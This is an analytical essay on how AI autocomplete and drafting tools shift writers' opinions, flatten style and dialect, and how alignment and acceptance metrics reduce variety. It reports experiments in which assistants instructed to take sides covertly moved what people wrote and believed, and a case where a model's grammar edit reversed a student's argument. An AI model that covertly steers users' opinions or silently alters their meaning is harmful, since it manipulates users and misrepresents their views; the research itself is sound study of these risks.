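Autocomplete can change the opinions people express in writing and, to a smaller extent, the opinions they report afterwards. Researchers have shown this with assistants they set up to favour one side. Nobody has shown it for suggestions in an ordinary email service, where the more likely risks are unintended bias and a loss of definite opinions.

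### An assistant that takes sides

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on an imitation Reddit page. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had autocomplete from GPT-3, with suggestions appearing about a second and a half after they stopped typing. For one group of those with autocomplete, a hidden instruction told the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other group, why it is bad.

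With only one instruction, GPT-3 tended to continue the writer's argument when the writer argued strongly for the opposite side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

Independent judges then labelled every sentence in the posts. People who wrote without an assistant called social media bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Jakesch and colleagues report that favourable sentences were twice as likely with the favourable assistant. But their model compares odds, and doubling the odds raises a share of 28% to about 44%, not 56%. The critical assistant doubled the odds of a critical sentence. On a scale from -1 to 1, each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

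Part of the shift seems to come from paid participants accepting whatever appeared so they could finish sooner. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds, but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Most people also did much of the writing themselves. Participants typed 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

After the task, participants answered a survey about social media. Among those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. That is a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant had an effect of 0.19 in the other direction. Both effects were less than half the size of the shift in the posts, so some people probably wrote things they did not come to believe.

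The two assistants moved opinion in opposite directions, so the presence of autocomplete alone cannot explain the result. But Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, because they feared that participants would then stick to their answers. The experiment therefore compares groups and can't show how far any one person moved. The researchers also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

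Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed found the suggestions unbalanced.

### Other political issues, and a warning that did not help

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested more divisive subjects with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some had autocomplete from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests and suggested about 24 words at a time. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote without suggestions.

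Another group wrote without autocomplete after reading a list of the model's arguments. Their opinions shifted less, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Encountering the arguments while writing seems to add to their effect.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among them, which would be a clear case of spillover. Williams-Ceci says more cautiously that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants. An average shift that includes them could still come mostly from the other 70%. People who refuse every suggestion may also already differ from everyone else, so comparing them with the group that wrote alone is not a fair test.

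Unlike the 2023 study, the second experiment asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now using GPT-4, made suggestions that leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. In an example from Science News, a writer typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who wrote with the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions toward the position in its suggestions, while people who wrote alone did not shift.

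The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they began and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected them to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected the idea that it had influenced them. A label on an email program's suggestions might therefore do little, although Williams-Ceci thinks a warning beside each biased suggestion could work better than a general one.

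### Writing in response to suggestions

Bhat and colleagues studied how suggestions get into a writer's argument by interviewing 19 people who had just written about social media with an assistant that favoured one side. Each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking at each point. The researchers also re-analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures add detail to that result but do not confirm it independently.

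Autocomplete appears when writers pause, which they often do to work out what to say next. One participant, a trained writer, described the interruption: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The essay covered fake news, mental health and harassment, none of which this person had meant to discuss.

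Most participants accepted a suggested sentence if they agreed with it. That is an easy test to pass, because people can agree with many statements they would never have thought of making. Two participants came to trust the assistant so much that they began pressing Tab before reading the whole suggestion. Others resisted the suggestions, but often by writing a rebuttal, which kept them on the subject the assistant had raised.

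Reading suggestions also took up much of the time they saved. In the re-analysed sessions, people with autocomplete took about 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269.

Bhat and colleagues sorted the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and contact with friends. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the final essay were about four times as high. When the researchers excluded accepted suggestions, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Each extra suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it in the essay, about two of them typed by the writer.

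These figures don't prove that the suggestions supplied the topics. Autocomplete continues what is already on the page, so someone who starts a sentence about bullying will see suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. But that comparison covers whole essays, including the suggestions people accepted, so the claim that suggestions also influence what people type themselves rests on the correlations and the interviews.

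Someone replying to an email about a delivery date already knows what to say, so a suggestion interrupts little planning. The process that Bhat and colleagues describe is more likely when a coworker asks for an opinion the writer has not yet formed.

### Essays that take no side

The assistants in these experiments had instructions to argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of using a language model that had no such instructions. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, however they liked.

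The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who wrote most of the text themselves, and the other 27 as heavy users, who had the model generate much or all of the essay. Twelve people refused to use the model at all. Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to take no side than essays by people who wrote alone (P = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so if 30 of every 100 unaided essays were neutral, for example, about 51 of every 100 heavily assisted ones would be.

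Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned access to the model, but people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let the model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The published comparison is therefore suggestive evidence, from a small group, that the model made essays more neutral.

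Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers did, yet were about equally satisfied with them. Their essays contained about half as many pronouns, because they argued less from personal experience and more from statistics and expert opinion. Light users' essays resembled the unaided ones. This fits Burtch's view that people keep whatever they specify, and it suggests that how much writing people delegate matters more than whether they have an assistant.

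### When a grammar check changes the meaning

In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection by leaving users out. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The researchers then had three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revise the same first drafts under various instructions, including one to fix only the grammar.

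The students' revisions changed the essays' embeddings slightly and in many different directions, while the models' changed them much more and mostly in the same direction. Even when the models were told to make minimal edits, their versions had 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts.

A model could also change the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and that perhaps America was not ready for them. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku edited the grammar, it reversed the student's reason, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but dropped the "perhaps", leaving a sentence that contradicts itself.

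In the main version of this test, the models received the expert's comments along with the instruction. Those comments often concerned content, so a model told to fix the grammar may have changed the content in response to them. The comments cannot explain all the changes, because the emotional tone of the essays changed even more when the researchers left the comments out.

These results seem to conflict with Sourati and colleagues' finding that rewriting largely preserves content. The results differ partly because a story's content is mostly a series of events, which a model can rephrase without losing any of them, while an argument can depend on a single "not" or "perhaps". The tasks also differed. Sourati and colleagues mostly asked models to rephrase a text, while Abdulhai and colleagues gave them feedback on how to improve it.

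The measures can also err in opposite directions. Sourati and colleagues counted content as preserved if the embeddings of the two versions were very similar, but this method can miss a reversed conclusion, because two essays that differ only in one "not" can have nearly identical embeddings. Abdulhai and colleagues treated a shift in the embeddings as a change in meaning, but embeddings also reflect style, which the models changed a great deal, so this method can exaggerate how much the meaning changed. An average shift also can't show how many essays switched sides.

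Both findings can be true of the same edit. A model asked to tidy "Perhaps we could move the launch to May?" might return "We should move the launch to May." This edit keeps the subject and the date but turns a tentative question into a recommendation.

### What remains when the help stops

Some effects of AI assistance continue after people stop using it, at least when they are generating ideas. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks every day for a week. The tasks included listing unusual uses for an everyday object and suggesting new features for a product. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days. On the five days between, 31 students used ChatGPT and the other 30 continued alone.

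The students with ChatGPT produced more original and more useful ideas while they had it, but most of that advantage was gone on the seventh day. The convergence in their ideas lasted longer. When everyone listed uses for a sponge without help a month after the experiment, the answers of students who had used ChatGPT had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the others. On the first day, before anyone used ChatGPT, the two groups' averages were 0.35 and 0.36.

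This is the best evidence here of a lasting effect, because students were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT or not and the groups started out similar. But with about 30 people in each group, a few students with similar habits could noticeably change the average.

A larger pair of experiments suggests how convergence might persist. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,100 people for *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*. Some of them listed unusual uses for three objects in turn. One group received seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, another received seven general strategies for finding ideas, and a third had no help. After playing the game Snake for a minute, all three groups listed uses for a new object without help.

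In this last round, the people who had received strategies still gave more similar answers than those who had received no help, while the people who had received ready-made ideas did not. A strategy for finding uses for a tyre is more help with a bottle than a specific use for a tyre is, so people who learn the same strategy may go on finding the same kinds of ideas. In the other experiment, people had to find one word that connected three others. Those who had received guidance from the model later did worse alone than those who had never had it.

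The pooled review *Does generative AI make us think alike?* finds stronger convergence in tasks with a narrow range of sensible answers than in open-ended ones such as listing uses for an object. Email replies also have a narrow range of sensible answers, so suggestions might make them much more alike. However, lasting effects on everyday messages may be limited to the phrases people pick up, because tapping "Sounds good" doesn't teach them a strategy they could use later.

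The shifts in opinion have not been tested in a comparable way. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session as the writing task, and Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured only short-term effects. Single-session experiments cannot show whether someone who writes with the same biased assistant every day would shift further each time or shift once and then stop.

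### Words that spread into speech, and words people avoid

Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues, which found that people had begun to use the language patterns of AI models when speaking. Speech is useful evidence of spillover because speakers have no autocomplete, so when a word that language models use often becomes more common in unscripted talk, people must be producing it themselves.

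Where they learned it is less clear. They may have picked it up from a chatbot, from articles that someone else wrote with one, or from a colleague. Some of these words might already have been spreading. The finding makes it more plausible that software can change people's own vocabulary, but it doesn't show that suggested replies or autocomplete have done so.

People may also start to avoid such words, which may be one reason "delve" rose and then fell in the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied. Researchers who had seen the word mocked as a sign of AI had a good reason to delete it. But newer models may also use it less often, which would have made it rarer even if nobody avoided it. Word counts from finished papers can't separate the two explanations.

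The tools could also affect people who don't use them, if those people start avoiding words associated with language models. A writer who has always liked the word "delve", for example, might give it up to escape suspicion. If many people drop the same words, their writing could become more alike in that respect, even as it becomes less like a language model's. This is less likely with suggested replies, since people can't easily stop saying "Thanks" or "Sounds good".

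### Deliberate tilt, accidental tilt and blandness

The experiments with opinionated autocomplete show what a company or government could do if it deliberately biased an assistant. None of them found a mail or messaging service doing this. Bhat and colleagues say that the persuasive effects may depend on the assistant having a definite opinion, and that their strongest conclusions apply only to systems that have one.

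An assistant's suggestions can also be biased without anyone intending it. GPT-4o's suggestions made Indian writers' essays more like American ones, and in the revised essays about self-driving cars, all three models shifted the text toward support for the cars. Both results concern what the essays said, and no one has tested whether unintended bias also changes what people believe.

An ordinary assistant would probably change beliefs much less than the deliberately tilted one did. In the 2023 experiment, suggested sentences for the intended side outnumbered those against it by at least 80 percentage points, and survey answers moved by about 10 points. If an ordinary assistant's suggestions favoured one side by 55% to 45% and the effect shrank in proportion, which is only an assumption, answers would move by a little over one point. An ordinary assistant would also tend to follow whatever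 the writer had already argued, as GPT-3 did until the researchers stopped it, so it would strengthen different opinions in different people.

Naaman told Science News that changing the outcome of an election could take only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". With a shift of 1.25 points, about 1.6 million people would have to write about the same issue, with suggestions that lean the same way, for 20,000 of them to change their survey answers, which are easier to change than votes. A service with billions of users could conceivably reach that many people, but most of their messages have nothing to do with politics.

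Blandness is a different problem because it removes opinions from a text without adding others. The main evidence is the neutral essays about money, which came from an unmodified commercial model, though not from an email service. Nobody has tested whether people who send a neutral text come to feel more neutral.

The closest evidence from real use comes from peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a major AI conference in 2026, where detection software classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. They compared about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by a language model. The AI-generated reviews commented more often on whether others could reproduce the work, and less often on whether the paper was clear. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. (The paper's abstract puts the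 gap at a full point, which these averages do not support.)

Both reviews were of the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain the gap. Reviewers who hand the job to a model may still be more hurried or more lenient than those who don't. Still, these were real judgments that affected other people, and the reviewers had sent them under their own names. Something similar could happen in email. If a manager asks, "Do you think we should hire her?", a colleague with doubts who lets a drafting tool answer may send a balanced list of strengths and weaknesses, and the manager may never learn that the colleague would have said no.

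## Whether convergence is a harm

Messages could become more alike without anyone being worse off. If everybody confirmed meetings in the same three words, it would be hard to say who was harmed. Convergence is more likely to do harm when recipients would have learned something from the words a person chose, or when one group has to give up its own way of writing. To judge the harm, it helps to assume that suggestions make messages noticeably more alike, whatever the true size of the effect.

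### Variety as a shared good

A person's writing style is distinctive only if other people write differently, so part of its value depends on how everyone else writes. People who accept a suggestion don't have to consider how their choice affects the value of other people's styles, so millions of people can each choose sensibly and still end up with less variety than they would have chosen together.

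In the model from *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, each writer decides how far to move from their own style (0) to the assistant's (1). The decision depends on the reward for clear, standard wording (*b*), the cost of departing from one's own style (*c*), and the value of being distinguishable from other people (θ). If these values are the same for everyone, each writer chooses

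(*b* − θ) / (*b* − θ + *c*)

but the group would be best off at

(*b* − 2θ) / (*b* − 2θ + *c*)

where a negative *b* − θ or *b* − 2θ counts as zero. The second formula subtracts θ twice because one writer's distinctiveness also benefits the others. If *b* is 3 and both *c* and θ are 1, writers move two thirds of the way to the assistant's style, although halfway would be best for all of them.

In the model, even people who decline to use the assistant are worse off, because the distance between their style and everyone else's shrinks. That result is less convincing, since an unusual writer may stand out more when everyone else sounds the same.

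The whole argument depends on θ, which is how much people value distinctiveness. If θ is zero, the two formulas give the same answer, and convergence is just useful standardization. The model comes with simulations but no estimate of θ from real writers. θ is presumably close to zero for a meeting confirmation.

The model assumes that only the writer benefits from standard wording, but a recipient with eighty unread emails also benefits from a reply that takes one glance to understand. If that benefit outweighs the lost contrast, people conform too little. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that individual choices add up to the best result, but determining whether people conform too much or too little requires evidence about what readers and writers value.

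Convergence is more clearly a harm in science. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hao and colleagues, which found that AI use raised individual researchers' output and citations three- to fivefold while the range of topics scientists studied shrank. But losing variety matters less in everyday messages, because an unusual sign-off is worth far less to a colleague than an unusual research topic is to other scientists.

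### What the wording tells the recipient

A bereaved person may take a long, thoughtful message as a sign that the sender cares, because it takes effort to write. A drafting tool can weaken that evidence. Suppose half of the people who get in touch care deeply and half are only being polite. If 80% of the first group and 10% of the second write a full paragraph, 89% of the paragraphs come from people who care deeply (0.8/0.9). If a drafting tool leads 70% of the polite group to write one, the figure falls to 53% (0.8/1.5). A paragraph is then weaker evidence of care, even when the sender cared and wrote every word themselves.

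The best reply is that wording was never very good evidence of how much a sender cares. Some people who care a great deal write stiffly, and help with phrasing may let them express what they feel. Printed sympathy cards have long used someone else's words without making condolences worthless. A sender can also still phone, visit or mention a particular memory. These alternatives limit the damage, but they take more effort than a message used to, and they don't help a recipient who has only the text.

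Rewriting also removes some clues to a writer's age and personality. A friend might regret losing them, but a job applicant who expects prejudice might be glad they are gone.

### Whose writing changes most

Default wording is closer to some people's usual style than to others'. People whose style differs most from it could lose the most by adopting it, and if they belong to a minority or a region with its own way of writing, the loss affects the group as well as the person.

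Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, tested the first part of this argument with 86 employees in Japan and 89 in the United States. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language, the first alone and the other two with an AI draft they could edit. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and full of apologies. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as "I apologize for the inconvenience", per 100 words.

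Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of these markers. The direct draft changed the Japanese participants' average by 3.70 markers per 100 words, while the apologetic draft changed it by 0.23. For Americans, the apologetic draft changed the average by 4.90 and the direct one by 0.53. Between 87% and 95% of the words in the assisted emails came from the draft, so it was almost inevitable that both groups would end up with similar averages and that the group whose unassisted emails differed more from the draft would change more.

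The experiment exaggerates the effect of ordinary drafts, because Sakai and colleagues chose the pairs that differed most in style. They also analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, 97% of the Japanese participants but 64% of the Americans. One American who declined wanted to write "from how I really felt". The language models they tried wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese user may get a draft that suits Japanese norms fairly well.

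Varieties within one language have less protection, because an assistant may treat them as mistakes. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools. Several complained that autocorrect changed words they used with friends. One expected the software to respond to "on fleek", slang for "exactly right", with "Did you mean flake?" and concluded that it "wasn't built for us". Thirteen people, many of them graduate students, can't show how common this is, but they describe a loss that average similarity scores would miss.

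People can also be suspected of using AI because of words they have always used. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in an email he had received was a sign of ChatGPT. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, collects replies from people in Nigeria and elsewhere who had learned such words at school. In a large collection of online news, the frequency of "delve into" nearly tripled in 2023, but the phrase was most common in Asian varieties of English, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. So some of the pressure to avoid such words falls on people who use them as ordinary English.

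Supporters of these tools can answer that prejudice against nonstandard English is older than AI, and that the tools help people get past it. Many of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed valued the tools for making their writing sound more professional. Ugwuanyi also describes what the linguist Christian Mair calls a "standardisation paradox", in which English becomes more uniform and more varied at once, partly because language models learn from many kinds of English.

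It isn't obvious that assistants should imitate every variety, either. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) finds drawbacks both in imitating them and in refusing to. When ChatGPT continued one interviewee's story in her own style, she called the attempt "almost disrespectful". These replies make a good case for offering standard English to people who want it at work, but not for "correcting" a text to a friend.

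### Groups that need their members to differ

Sourati and colleagues argue that groups solve some problems better when their members take different approaches. Suppose five people review a plan, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Then suppose they all send comments drafted by the same assistant, which has a 50% chance of finding the flaw and gives everyone the same answer. Each person is now more likely to catch the flaw, but the group's chance has fallen from 83% to 50%.

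This argument holds only if people's ideas converge, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that their wording does. Shared wording may even help, since colleagues have to understand one another before they can combine what they know. The argument applies when an email asks for someone's judgment, but not when a group is choosing between Tuesday and Thursday, because that choice has no hidden flaw to find.

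### The comparison with earlier standardization

Print, dictionaries, schools and spellcheckers also made writing more uniform, and few people would give up the gains in mutual understanding. If that uniformity was worthwhile, why object when software adds a little more?

*Dialect, language, nation* (Joseph, Rutten and Vosters, 2020) reviews the best-known account of how a standard language develops, which the linguist Einar Haugen published in 1966. In his account, a community selects one variety, codifies it in grammars and dictionaries, accepts it, and extends it to new uses such as science. Later linguists added the role of printing and schools in spreading the standard.

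Language can converge without anyone intending it. Joseph and colleagues cite research that attributes the convergence of German spelling in the sixteenth century more to changes in printing than to the decisions of language experts. Suggested replies are similar, since Google was trying to save people typing, not to reform English. According to *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), the spread of standard languages and mass schooling produced the large body of fairly uniform text that makes language models possible.

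The comparison with standard spelling is weakest on the benefits. Standard spelling helps strangers read one another's letters, but moving everyone from "Fine" to "Sounds good!" adds almost nothing to comprehension, because anyone who reads English already understands both. Spelling rules also leave people free to say what they like, whereas a set of three replies suggests both the answer and its tone.

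Earlier standardization also did harm. Haugen observed that choosing one variety as the norm gives its speakers "a head start in the race for power and position". One person who objected to Graham's remark about "delve" recalled that "many of us were flogged for using vernacular in school". People can ignore a suggested reply without being punished, so the pressure is far milder. Still, the history shows only that standardization can do more good than harm, and those who bore most of the harm often had little say in it.

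### Who gains access

Suggestions help some people write messages that would otherwise have taken an hour or that they would never have sent. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research in which autistic workers described a language model as "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarizes a survey of students with conditions such as dyslexia and ADHD, who commonly used ChatGPT when they had trouble concentrating or organizing their thoughts. It also describes a study in which a dyslexic student wondered how much people still need to learn spelling if software can correct it.

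The best evidence on second-language writers comes from research papers. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports that AI-assisted writing increased more in countries with lower English proficiency. Scientists whose use grew more also tended to publish somewhat more, though this may be partly because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. Second-language writers face some of the same difficulties in work emails.

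These benefits are large compared with a small loss of variety, but most of them don't require everyone to write alike. Software can correct the spelling of a person with dyslexia without suggesting the same sentence it suggests to a colleague. It can also offer polite phrases to second-language writers who need them without showing them to native speakers who haven't asked.

Wide use of suggestions may help disabled writers by making assistance unremarkable. *Why So Serious?* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people who use communication aids, such as devices that speak typed or selected text, worried that AI-written replies would make them seem unable to communicate or unwilling to make the effort. If everyone uses suggestions, readers can infer little about a sender's abilities from a stock reply. The same loss of information that weakens a condolence message would protect these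 writers.

### Whether a tap is consent

A defender of suggestions can argue that people who send "Sounds good!" choose to send it. They see the words, can ignore them, and know better than any researcher how much the saved seconds matter to them. On this view, if each choice is free and informed, the overall pattern is what people wanted.

Tapping a suggested reply doesn't imply consent to convergence, because people can consent only to what they know about and are able to refuse. Someone who taps a reply knows what the recipient will read, but not how many other people are sending the same sentence, and refusing would leave the total almost unchanged. Similarly, a person who decides to drive to work hasn't agreed to the traffic jam. Convergence also affects recipients and people who have switched suggestions off, and neither group consented by tapping. The consent that Google asks for in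 Europe covers processing the contents of mail, not convergence.

Convergence isn't wrong just because people didn't consent to it. Slang also spreads without consent, and Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that cultural norms change all the time. No language could change if everyone affected had to agree to each change. Suggestions differ from slang because an identifiable company selects the wording and could select something else, so it is better to ask what entitles the company to make that choice.

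### Whether "off" is neutral

Leaving suggestions off looks like the neutral default because people keep writing as they did before. It is neutral in one sense, since no company proposes an answer the user didn't ask for.

Leaving suggestions off by default favors fluent writers, who lose little without them. A person with dyslexia first has to learn that the feature exists and then find the setting, and research on defaults suggests that many people never change one. Writing without suggested text is also subject to outside influence. The people Basoah and colleagues interviewed found it hurtful when word processors put red lines under words they knew were correct, and spellcheckers were doing that long before language models.

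So with suggestions off, writers avoid a new influence but remain subject to the older ones, which give an advantage to educated native speakers. That is a reason to make writing help easy to find, but only a weak reason to show everyone the same wording unasked.

### Whether companies may set conversational norms

USC Dornsife quotes the psychologist Yalda Daryani as saying that AI is "deciding what sounds polite". More exactly, companies make those decisions when they choose the training text, the instructions to raters and the suggestions to display. *Language in the age of AI technology* (Erdocia, Schneider and Migge, 2025) points out that company decisions, unlike state rules, do not pass through a democratic process.

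The president of the Royal Spanish Academy, which has overseen Spanish since 1713, complained that machines follow "the canon of Silicon Valley" and that most automatic correctors contain fewer than 80,000 words, compared with 94,400 entries in the academy's dictionary. The academy can't punish anyone for bad Spanish, and its president describes its rules as a "soft law" that people follow because of the academy's prestige. It has made agreements with companies including Google and Microsoft to bring their products closer to its standard.

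The academy is a poor model of democratic control, though. Erdocia and colleagues describe a select group that traditionally made its decisions behind closed doors and didn't appoint a woman until 1978. English has no such academy, and few people would want a public body to approve the wording of their personal messages. Commercial influence on language isn't new. *Publishing Nations*, an article on how European ethnic groups standardized their languages, discusses Benedict Anderson's thesis about the profit motive of early printers and booksellers.

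The small number of companies involved is new, and so is the difficulty of seeing their choices. Anyone can open a dictionary and dispute an entry, as Spanish speakers have done with the academy's definitions on social media, but a Gmail user can't look up which replies Google has ruled out or why. Users can ignore a suggestion or change provider, which makes the companies' influence more legitimate than a compulsory rule would be, but they can't object to choices they don't know about.

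A company that offers suggested replies can't avoid choosing which wording to favour, so it can reasonably be expected to explain its choices. Offering no suggestions would leave wording to users but withdraw help from people who need it. If the company offers any, it has to decide which to show. Showing the most probable reply favours the majority, and showing the one that people tap most favours whatever is quick and agreeable. Offering replies at random, in proportion to how often people already use them, would change the language least of these three methods, but the company would still have to decide whose messages to count and whether to include the rude ones. Google made choices of this kind when it added a negative option to Smart Reply and removed gendered pronouns from Smart Compose.

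### Which messages the arguments reach

A useful test of harm is whether the recipient would want to know that thousands of other people had sent the same words. Almost nobody would want to know this about a meeting time, a delivery address or "Got it, thanks". For such messages, suggestions save time and the arguments for harm are all weak.

Condolences, apologies and serious thanks are different because the recipient reads them partly to judge how much the sender cares. Something is lost when a tool supplies the sentiment, but not when it only corrects the language. If someone writing in a second language describes a memory of the person who died and asks for help with the grammar, the family still receives something that nobody else could have sent.

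Political messages raise a separate problem. A representative who receives a thousand similar emails about a bill can't easily tell whether the senders thought about it or accepted the same draft. Any slant in the suggestions also reaches the representative as if it were public opinion. The shared-good argument is strongest here, because other citizens have an interest in an accurate picture of what people think.

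Requests for professional judgment call for similar caution. Messages between friends matter less to the public, but dialect and private jokes belong in them, and few people need help sounding professional there. One stock reply to a friend's dinner invitation does no harm, but if every answer for a year comes from the same three suggested replies, the friend may reasonably start to wonder how much the sender cares.

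## How to set defaults when the stakes come from scale

"Sounds good!" is a harmless answer to a dinner invitation. Any harm comes from how often the same sentence recurs across all the replies a service's users send, and how far those replies as a whole lean toward agreement or warmth, so inspecting a single reply won't reveal it.

The usual methods of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people want, evaluate one output at a time. Human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, filters block offensive or dangerous answers, and product teams count how often people accept suggestions. Because none of these methods evaluates the outputs together, a million identical replies can each get a good score.

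### What an acceptance test leaves out

Imagine an email service tests two ways of suggesting replies to invitations, each on a million messages. In one group, everyone sees "Sounds good!", and 30% of people send it. In the other, the service picks at random from ten friendly acceptances, such as "Count me in" and "Happy to come", and 27% of people send the one they see.

| | "Sounds good!" for everyone | Ten replies, varied between people |
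|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 300,000 | 270,000 |
| Share of messages with the most common suggestion | 30% | 2.7% |
| Chance that two random messages contain the same suggestion | 9% | 0.7% |

With groups this large, chance typically moves the gap between the two acceptance rates by about 0.06 percentage points, so it can't plausibly explain a gap of three points. The team chooses "Sounds good!" for everyone. It never learns that repetition was twelve times as high, because a standard test records only acceptance rates.

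Variety has a cost too. Another 30,000 people have to type their own answer, and if that takes three seconds each, they lose 25 hours between them. The loss is less than a tenth of a second per message, so it is also a tiny effect that matters only in total. A fair comparison has to add up both sides:

score = acceptance rate − λ × repetition

Repetition is the chance in the last row of the table, and λ is the weight the service gives to avoiding it. In the standard test, λ is zero. With these invented figures, the varied set scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.36. Nobody has measured the right value, which is presumably close to zero for meeting times and higher for condolences.

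Engineers could build this score into an ordinary ranking system. If a phrase already makes up a share *q* of all messages, one more copy adds to repetition in proportion to 2*q*, so the system can rank phrases by

chance of acceptance × (1 − 2λ*q*)

At a λ of 0.5, "Sounds good!" scores 0.21 once it makes up 30% of messages, lower than the 0.26 for a phrase that makes up 2.7%. In 2017, Google instead gave common replies a bonus because people tapped them more often.

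Smart Reply's acceptance rate fell when Google stopped making the three suggested replies differ from one another, so a test based on acceptance favors variety on each person's screen. That doesn't ensure variety across users, because everyone can still receive the same three replies.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Language models lose variety earlier, during training. Raters tend to prefer text that seems familiar, which researchers call typicality bias, and training on their choices makes the model favour typical answers. In a common form of this training, the ideal result is

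new probability ∝ old probability × exp(rating/β)

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its old habits, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the rating includes a familiarity bonus of α × log(old probability), the bonus alone turns this into

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

A model might open thank-you notes in three ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α equals β, training squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. The rarest opening almost disappears, even though no rater thought it was bad. The bonus has the same mathematical form as the one Google deliberately added to Smart Reply.

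*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which training on example answers preserved variety, while training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced it. After the second kind of training, when a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers all had essentially the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA. That test asks about common misconceptions, so developers often want the answers to agree. A thank-you note has no correct opening, so the same narrowing doesn't make it more accurate.

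Raters' taste is one cause, and preference models are another. Developers usually train these models to predict what raters would choose, then use them to score far more answers than people could read. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models had learned to favor surface features like those in its title (an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12).

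Using AI judges instead of people probably wouldn't help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work in which such judges favoured text they found easy to predict, whoever had written it. It also finds that the later stages of training make a model's writing more predictable but barely change what it prefers as a judge. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that writes with more variety would also favour variety in others' writing.

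### Judging a suggestion as a policy

The alternative is to judge a suggestion as a rule for everyone who will receive it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls Claude's decisions about how to respond "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic recommends imagining 1,000 people who send the same message and finding the best response to all of them. Its main example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should probably answer.

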